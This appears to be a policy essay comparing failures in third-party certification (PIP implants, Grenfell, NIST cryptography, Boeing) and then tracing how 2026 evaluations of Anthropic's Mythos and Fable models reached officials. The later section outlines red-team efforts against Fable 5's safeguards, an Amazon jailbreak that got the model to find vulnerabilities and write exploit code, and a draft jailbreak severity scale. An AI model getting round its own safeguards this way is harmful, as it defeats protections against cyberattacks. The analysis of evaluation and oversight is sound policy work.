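| PIP breast implants | EU legislators and standards bodies | A notified body | The same notified body | The national authority that designated it |
| Cladding on Grenfell Tower | The British government | Fire laboratories | Private certifiers for products, the council for the building | The national accreditation service |
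| Cryptographic modules | NIST | Accredited laboratories | A joint US-Canadian programme | NIST's accreditation service, and the programme's own reviewers |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing | The FAA, relying partly on Boeing staff | An FAA office that oversees Boeing |

### Eight visits to an implant factory

Hundreds of thousands of women received silicone breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. EU law required the implants' design and the factory's quality system to be approved by a notified body, a kind of organisation that the AI Act also uses for some products. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. But PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an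 unusual number of ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using approved silicone.

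A notified body had fewer duties than patients probably assumed. It had to examine the design documents, inspect the factory as part of its audit, and return periodically. It could arrive unannounced, order tests and demand records, but the Court of Justice of the European Union found that it had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. It did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court reasoned that its duty to withdraw bad certificates would otherwise be meaningless.

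An inspector who never looks at invoices or implants is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige them to look. The US Food and Drug Administration had already found problems in 2000, when it visited PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in America. It listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice.

Palmer and Campbell's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) explains that the court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue one directly. A French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts at first rejected such claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, the litigation went back and forth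 until a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. The threat of liability probably does little to make inspectors more careful when cases take this long to resolve.

### Stricter rules, too few notified bodies

In 2017 the EU adopted a much tougher regulation on medical devices, which applied from May 2021. Notified bodies now have to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the product. National and EU experts jointly assess each body before a member state designates it, and existing bodies had to reapply.

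These changes addressed what had gone wrong at PIP, but they created a shortage of notified bodies. By January 2023, only 36 had qualified under the new regulation. According to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Nearly 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire between 2022 and May 2024. Because there were too few notified bodies to assess every device in time, hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe.

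In March 2023 the EU extended many of the weak certificates that its reform was meant to replace. Manufacturers got until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk of the device, as long as they had applied for a new certificate and met some other conditions. The EU had raised the standard for testers and the amount of work per device at the same time, without first making sure enough testers would qualify.

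### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in one flat spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people (Specification Online, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report*, 2024). The public inquiry's second report, published in September 2024, explains how combustible panels and insulation came to be on the building.

The building regulations required external walls to resist the spread of fire. The official guidance on how to achieve this, Approved Document B, accepted a rating called "Class 0" for the outer surface. A product could earn Class 0 in small laboratory tests, which were a poor guide to how a panel with a plastic core would burn on a tall building. The government had evidence of this from a large test it commissioned in 2001, in which panels of this kind burned violently, but it kept the results confidential and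 didn't tighten the guidance. The inquiry found that officials were well aware of the risk by 2016.

Manufacturers exploited the confusion. Arconic, which made Grenfell's panels, knew from its own tests that they performed much worse when folded into the "cassette" shape later used on the tower than when riveted flat. It didn't give those results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier. The BBA's 2008 certificate then led readers to believe that the panels met Class 0 in either form. The inquiry blamed Arconic's dishonesty, but also the BBA's incompetence and its willingness to accommodate customers.

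Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. In 2014 the insulation passed a large-scale fire test after Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points on the test wall. The test report didn't mention the boards, so a designer would have thought that the insulation had passed without them. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran the test and wrote the report, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found it complicit.

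BRE was a government laboratory until 1997. The inquiry dated its poor work on external walls to 1991, so public ownership hadn't guaranteed rigorous testing either. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* presents the inquiry's account as a story of commercial corruption after privatisation, and such corruption is probably part of the explanation.

The UK Accreditation Service was supposed to catch weak testers and certifiers. According to the inquiry, its assessments lacked rigour, it didn't always pursue the failings it found, and it relied heavily on the organisations it assessed to be candid. The architect, the contractors and the council's building control officers could all point to a certificate or somebody else's expertise. The inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for making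 sure they were suitable.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create a regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, because it would be overseeing its own work. This is a reasonable objection to a regulator running a laboratory, but a public body can instead leave the tests to private laboratories and review every result itself, as the American and Canadian governments do for cryptography.

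### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data and protects the keys. One module may be part of hundreds of products, from browsers to military radios, so a single mistake can spread widely. US federal agencies have to use validated modules for sensitive but unclassified data. The process has four steps:

1. NIST publishes the security requirements, known as FIPS 140, and detailed instructions for testing them.
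2. The vendor makes a contract with an accredited laboratory, as NIST (2016) describes, and gives it the module and its documents.
3. The laboratory tests the module against the published instructions and submits a report.
4. Reviewers at NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security examine the report, send questions back to the laboratory, and issue a certificate if they are satisfied.

NIST therefore writes the rules, accredits the laboratories through one of its own programmes, and shares the final decision. What it has handed over is the testing. A laboratory that wants to please its customer still has to convince reviewers whom the customer doesn't pay for a favourable result. (The programme charges a fee, but that doesn't depend on the outcome.)

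Testing of cryptographic modules finds many faults. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that 80 of 164 modules had security flaws, in areas such as key management and random number generation. Of 332 encryption algorithms tested separately, 88 had security flaws. NIST's 2011 handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, reports that 61% of modules had security flaws, which vendors corrected during testing. By then the programme had issued 1,572 certificates to more than 350 vendors.

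NIST concluded that without the programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That is a bit too strong, because some vendors would have found their own mistakes eventually, and the figures count a module with one minor flaw the same as a module with ten serious ones. The figures are still unusually good evidence, because few certification schemes can show how many faults they removed before anyone bought the product.

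However, a well-run test doesn't correct a flawed standard. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after leaked documents pointed to a deliberate weakness, and it withdrew the generator the following year. In the meantime, laboratories could correctly confirm that a module implemented the generator as written. People outside the chain of roles eventually exposed the problem.

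### The queue for validation

Validation has been slow for years. NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" in 2022. According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), a review of 30 recent validations found that they took an average of 348 days. Reviewers had to go through hundreds of pages of technical documents, often in unsearchable files.

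Most of that time can be waiting. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* follows a security module for Amazon's servers that spent 377 days on the programme's list in 2025 and 2026:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 329 |
| First review | 25 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 9 |
| Reviewers considering the answers | 14 |

Reviewers had the module for only 39 days, about a tenth of the total time. Faster reading would have saved at most a few weeks, but more reviewers could have saved most of a year.

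NIST's programme for validating cryptographic modules was short of staff. In a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the programme had about 15 staff and counted 236 modules in process in September 2025. It had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years. The NIST laboratory that runs the programme lost about 89 employees in the year before CyberScoop's report. David Hawes, the programme manager, said the queue had shrunk despite those losses and would have shrunk further without them.

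Delay can also weaken security. When a vendor fixes a flaw in a module, the old certificate may not cover the new version, and agencies then have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one. Certificates under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, stopped being valid for new systems after 21 September 2026, so a vendor with a sound product could also lose sales if its replacement was still in the queue.

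In 2024 the programme tried a less rigorous review, issuing interim certificates that lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) acknowledges that this review gave less assurance. The testing laboratories disagree about how much it helped. atsec described the queue as much improved, while Lawlor wrote a year later that the measure hadn't significantly shortened waiting times. Buyers could at least see from the shorter term that the assurance was weaker, whereas the EU gave them no such signal when it extended the old device certificates.

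The backlog fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules in Process List* had 182 modules, of which it displayed 174. Only 12 of those were waiting for a first review, 72 were under review, and 65 were back with the laboratories, which had to answer comments or resubmit. Part of the delay has therefore moved from the reviewers to the laboratories, and hiring more reviewers would now help less than getting better initial reports.

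NIST had already automated the testing of individual cryptographic algorithms, and its next project is to automate the validation of whole modules. In the algorithm tests, a NIST server sends inputs to the vendor's software, which encrypts them, and the server checks the results. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) described the existing module validation process as heavily manual and out of step with the industry. A follow-up draft with the same title (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that will become the new "front door". It will determine which requirements apply to each type of module and immediately alert the laboratory if evidence is missing or inconsistent. Reviewers can then concentrate on requirements that computers can't easily check.

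The server can check whether a report is complete, but not whether the laboratory ran the test or interpreted the results sensibly. This limitation matters more because the project also supports a plan for accredited organisations to test their own products and report directly to NIST. The risk seems small for algorithms, because NIST chooses the inputs and knows the right answers. But for something like physical tamper resistance, the government would be relying on a company's own employees to report bad news about its product, roughly as the FAA did with Boeing.

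### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has delegated some certification work to industry for more than 50 years because it has too few engineers to check everything and manufacturers know their aircraft best. Under a scheme from 2005, it authorises a unit inside the manufacturer, whose members make findings on the agency's behalf while remaining company employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both cases, flight software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had, on several occasions, not passed on important safety information to the agency. Nothing required them to do so. Business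 Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016, but that Boeing did not adequately change the design.

Boeing also wasn't obliged to report a simulator test in which one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot responds within four seconds.

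In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA had known about conflicts of interest for some time. In a 2015 settlement that covered a range of manufacturing and compliance problems, it barred the two most senior people in Boeing's unit from advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million in the settlement, and had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the period when most of the violations took place.

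The House report, written by Democratic staff, is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports much of it. The auditors found that Boeing's unit wasn't adequately independent and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing also struggled to combine oversight with their own certification work.

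The auditors' most worrying finding may be that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The 737 MAX was the 12th variation on a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in an old model. Boeing and the FAA could complete every required step without considering how the new software, the sensor and a surprised pilot would interact. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, but the inspector general's website still lists two as open, including one to update the rule for changed aircraft.

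The FAA could also have acted on its own analysis. In December 2018, after the first crash, it estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

Flying became far safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, so these cases don't show that delegation always fails. An agency with a few dozen engineers per manufacturer could hardly repeat all of a manufacturer's work. But the FAA needed enough expertise to know which parts it should not delegate, and it didn't have the information to make that choice for MCAS.

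### Comparing the causes

Payment by the tested company is the cause people mention most often, and it was present in all four cases. It did the most harm at Grenfell, where certifiers and laboratories accommodated their customers. Its effect is easier to measure in credit ratings, because the agencies once charged investors instead of the companies that issued bonds. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, when the difference disappeared. One later consequence was that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

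Cryptography laboratories have the same incentive, but their customers can't buy a certificate from them. They also have much less room to interpret the rules, because NIST publishes the test instructions along with the standard. Ambiguous rules did a lot of damage in building products and medical devices. Class 0 allowed a manufacturer to present a dangerous panel as acceptable, and TÜV Rheinland was able to avoid ever making an unannounced visit because the directive used the word "may". But writing precise instructions for every requirement is part of what made the cryptography reports so long.

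Clear rules don't help if only the manufacturer knows the relevant facts. Arconic had the cassette results, PIP knew what was in its gel, and Boeing had the simulator test. The FAA case differs from the other two because part of the problem was that the agency lacked the capacity to ask the right questions, and better engineers would have helped. PIP set out to deceive its inspectors, but a proper inspection would only have required someone willing to read invoices.

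The lack of overall responsibility was most serious at Grenfell, where each organisation looked at one product, one test or one document, and nobody had to show that the finished wall was safe. Something similar happened with MCAS, even though the FAA had clear legal responsibility for the whole aircraft. Making one body responsible for the whole is therefore not enough unless it also gets the information it needs.

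The shortage of testers caused less direct harm than the other problems, but it tended to undo the solutions to them. The EU had to extend old certificates, the cryptography programme temporarily lowered its standard of review, and the FAA delegated more than it could supervise.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The best evidence is for changing who chooses and pays the tester. It comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second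 year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested the measures together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat checks. Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than repeating a judgement about an aircraft's software. Still, no other safeguard has been tested this well. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a system that would have assigned credit rating agencies to many securities, but Congress reduced the proposal to a study, and regulators never adopted the system.

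Government review of each private test report also has reasonable support. The cryptography figures show that the whole process removes many flaws, though they don't separate the flaws that laboratories found from the further ones that reviewers found. Reviewers send back enough reports to suggest that they don't approve them automatically. The government has to pay for enough reviewers, or a backlog of reports will create pressure to relax the rules.

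The evidence on unannounced inspections comes mainly from cases. Surprise visits would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide, especially if inspectors had compared purchases of approved gel with sales of implants. Such visits are cheap and seem clearly worthwhile where a company might prepare for an inspection. They would not have helped with Class 0 or MCAS, where the weakness was in the rules or the design.

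Accreditation by itself has a poor record in these industries. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated, and the accreditation service had approved both BRE and the BBA. An accreditor that mainly examines procedures may not notice when a tester follows them badly or bends them for a customer. A public body that licenses AI evaluators would face the same problem unless it repeated some of their tests.

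Protecting a manufacturer's certification staff from pressure helps somewhat, but it doesn't remove their conflict of interest. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information such as changes to flight-control software. It also gave the FAA a say over who serves in a company's certification unit and made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with the unit's members. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing still influenced the members' pay and could rank them for layoffs.

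## Getting findings to the people who decide: Claude Mythos in 2026

A test result changes what happens to a model only if it reaches somebody with the power and a reason to act. Anthropic's Mythos models are a good case because in 2026 two governments tested them, other companies looked for flaws in them, and the US government forced two of them offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Much of the reporting from Washington relies on anonymous sources, many of whom had taken sides in the dispute.

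### April: a limited release and a public test

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the general public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Bloomberg, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat*, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, it gave 12 American technology and financial firms early access so they could patch their software before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

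Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the company relied on its own judgement. It could act quickly because its employees had measured the model. But nobody outside the company could tell how dangerous the next model would have to be for Anthropic to hold it back too.

According to CEPA, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. AISI published its evaluation on 13 April, according to the newsletter *The Mythos Boomerang*. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once it had access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether a well-defended company would withstand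 an attack.

AISI reported a clear finding and stated its limits, but nobody had a duty to respond. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the evaluation had made other countries keen to learn from AISI, Reuters reported. Anthropic had restricted the model before AISI published its report, so the report mainly supported that decision.

In a later round, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly with extra safeguards, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Without a public threshold, nothing required the companies to treat the two models alike.

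The American government's route was less visible. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relays a Politico report, which Reuters couldn't confirm, that CAISI was testing the model's hacking skills in April. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Staff on at least three congressional committees also received or requested briefings from Anthropic, so Congress learned about the model partly from its developer.

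A finding can also change on its way to politicians. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reports a weaker version from an anonymous official. In a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment. The official's version is a good reason to repair the systems quickly, but a senator who believed Warner's might want the model taken off the market.

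### June: the export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the public and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners received it.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private evaluators and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. This testing gave the government access to the safeguards in time to object, but nobody had settled how serious a jailbreak would have to be to stop a release.

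This account of the dispute's main events relies on Anthropic's statements, including *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and on news reports such as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models, having told the government several times about the plan for Fable 5 and heard no objection | Release on record; the warnings from an anonymous source close to Anthropic (Axios) |
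| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a jailbreak for Fable 5 | Anonymous sources familiar with Amazon (Herrera and Nolan) |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anonymous source at Anthropic (Axios) |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reaches Anthropic, barring foreign nationals from both models without a licence | On record (Anthropic) |
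| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic disables both models for everyone, because it can't check users' nationality | Shutdown and reason on record; time from news reports |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again | On record (Anthropic) |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and access returns the next day | On record (Anthropic) |

Trump seems to have made the decision on his officials' advice. Two anonymous White House officials told The Washington Post (*How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*) that, after Amazon's warning, the administration decided to ask him to authorise the controls. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said Lutnick called Anthropic at Trump's direction. Transformer describes Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Trump's adviser David Sacks and several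 business leaders competing for influence, with Lutnick apparently less important. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence.

The official account gives testing a bigger role. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issues export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI may well have warned about the model's abilities earlier. But it published no assessment that outsiders could use to check whether the evidence justified a recall, and officials had only about a day to test the particular jailbreak between Amazon's warning and their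 demand.

The jailbreak itself looks minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. She had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

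If they are right, Amazon had found a real gap in the safeguards but hadn't shown that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. A decision rule could have required officials to compare Fable 5 with a few other models before acting. They would have needed access to those models but no secret knowledge.

The administration had an informal threshold. An anonymous official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. The threshold concerned ability, but the government's complaint about Fable 5 was about its safeguards. The requirement to go through the administration was also hard to reconcile with the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier, which ruled out compulsory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*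 (2026) reports that critics saw the controls as a de facto licence requirement.

The government could clearly compel Anthropic, although its legal basis for doing so was doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had relied on powers that Congress never designed for AI systems that anyone can use over the internet. Kessler said letters of this kind don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. That made the controls quicker to impose but left fewer people able to ask what the evidence showed.

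### Other reasons for the controls

Some officials had wanted export controls before Amazon found anything. According to The Washington Post's anonymous sources, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, which officials approved. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA pushed for controls, while others in the administration urged caution.

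A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account, saying the company had not withheld the firm's name and had quickly cut off its access. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the controls to suspected Chinese use of Mythos, citing an anonymous source. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks publicly gave a different reason, saying the administration acted reluctantly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to deal with the jailbreak.

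These explanations are compatible. Amazon's report may have given officials an occasion to do something they were already considering, and Amazon also had unusually good access to them. Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and he spoke to the treasury secretary the same day. A small evaluator could hardly have got that access, even with stronger evidence.

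### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The anonymous official quoted by Axios said that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient, and that the company then made further fixes. If the official is right, this is the clearest example in June of a government test changing what a developer did.

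Anthropic described CAISI's view differently, writing that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any rival's and still fail to satisfy a government. Without a stated requirement, nobody could say how strong the safeguards had to be. The public also had to learn CAISI's findings from an anonymous official and from the company whose safeguards it had tested.

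Agency heads gave the final approvals. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official kept pushing for more industry-friendly terms. Lutnick then posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic promised to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or "if circumstances change", and the second condition gives a developer little idea of what to avoid.

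### A rule written afterwards

Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their proposed scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
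- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessors can raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the assessment ends there, at level 0.

By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score 0 because other available models could do the same things. That score may be right, but the rule would have cleared the product of a company that was helping to write it. Someone without a product to sell should therefore test and approve the rule before a government relies on it.

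The draft's baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A changing baseline makes sense for a single jailbreak, but as a rule for a whole industry it has the same weakness as judging a release against rivals' models. A government could use the four questions but choose its own baseline and the level at which it would act.

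### September and October: British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company bypassed the institute. AISI pointed out in a published letter that no other organisation outside the United States had the model either, so Anthropic hadn't singled AISI out. American government testers had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

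The White House reportedly asked that British testers not receive Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, until after an American review. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report relayed by ITPro and based on anonymous sources. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before June. So either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or earlier American reviews had ended soon enough for AISI to test afterwards.

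AISI ran a good test in April, but no one was obliged to use the result, and in September it couldn't produce one. The Americans had a reasonable argument for being the first to review a model that might expose flaws in their own classified systems, and a delay of a week or two would probably do little harm. But if their review lasts until the release, AISI can't find flaws in time for the developer to fix them beforehand. Americans also lose a source of published findings, because AISI published its April evaluation within a week, while the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

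The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest models, but he didn't list them all, so it isn't clear whether they included Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express quotes him as "very confident" of continued access after talks with the American government. AISI's access had therefore come to depend on good relations between the British and American governments as well as on its agreements with developers.

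### Repairs and restrictions

Findings led to action most reliably when they went to somebody who could repair the fault. OpenAI, for example, repaired faults in GPT-5 after AISI's tests. Outside the AI companies, Mozilla dealt with 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, according to *The Mythos Boomerang*, which mostly credits Mythos. In both cases, the findings described specific faults, and the people who received them had little reason to argue.

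Reporting a finding to the developer works less well when the developer disagrees about the danger. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government, but Anthropic considered the finding minor and trained the new classifier only after the export controls. Government pressure therefore led to a fix that Amazon's report alone had not, though the fix also blocked more of users' requests and may have improved safety only slightly. A developer is even less likely to act on its own if the remedy is to withdraw a profitable product. Anthropic's restraint in April shows that a developer can choose to hold back, but that decision was entirely Anthropic's.

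On the government route, officials considered the finding alongside China, the reliability of Anthropic's access list, their earlier quarrel with the company and the competitiveness of American AI. Some of these concerns could have led to the same controls even if Fable 5 had passed every test.

### What elected officials should weigh

Other interests also counted, which isn't necessarily a fault. A cyber test can't detect that a company has given its model to a firm with suspected ties to China, and elected leaders, not CAISI's engineers, have the mandate to decide how much the country should risk to stay ahead of a rival. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

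This is a good argument for letting officials overrule a test result, but it doesn't justify leaving everyone unsure what the result was or why they overruled it. A better classifier in Fable 5 was a strange condition for lifting the controls if the main worry in June was Chinese access. If officials were mainly worried about the jailbreak, they needed to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so its engineers first had to work out what to fix. In the House hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told a different critic that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

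A good handover would need only a few documents. The testers would write down what they had tested, how the model compared with others, and how uncertain they were. The official who received this would have to reply within a fixed time and give any other reasons for the decision. Secret reasons could go to the congressional intelligence committees. In an emergency, the official could act first and explain a few days later, much as the 1983 committee on chemical risks proposed for urgent regulation. None of this would have stopped Trump from imposing the controls in June, but it would have let Congress and Anthropic see which problem he was trying to solve.

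Anyone judging whether a finding can lead to a decision could ask these questions:

1. Has somebody with a public mandate said in advance which result calls for action? In April AISI had no such threshold to compare its results with, and in June the administration's threshold was a remark by an anonymous official.
2. Can the tester get the model early enough for its findings to matter? AISI could with Fable 5 but not with Mythos 5.1.
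3. Does the test show what the model adds to the tools attackers already have? Amazon's jailbreak looked much less alarming once Anthropic had tried the same tasks on weaker models.
4. Is there a rule for a result that experts interpret differently? CAISI reportedly found Fable 5's safeguards both extraordinarily strong and, at first, not good enough.
5. Does a particular official have to receive the finding and reply? Nobody had to answer AISI's April report, and Amazon's warning reached Bessent because Jassy happened to be on a call with the White House.
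6. Do that official's powers fit the problem? Controls aimed at foreign nationals took both models away from Americans too.
7. Does the finding reach decision-makers in the tester's own words? Warner's account of the classified tests was much stronger than the one an official gave the press.
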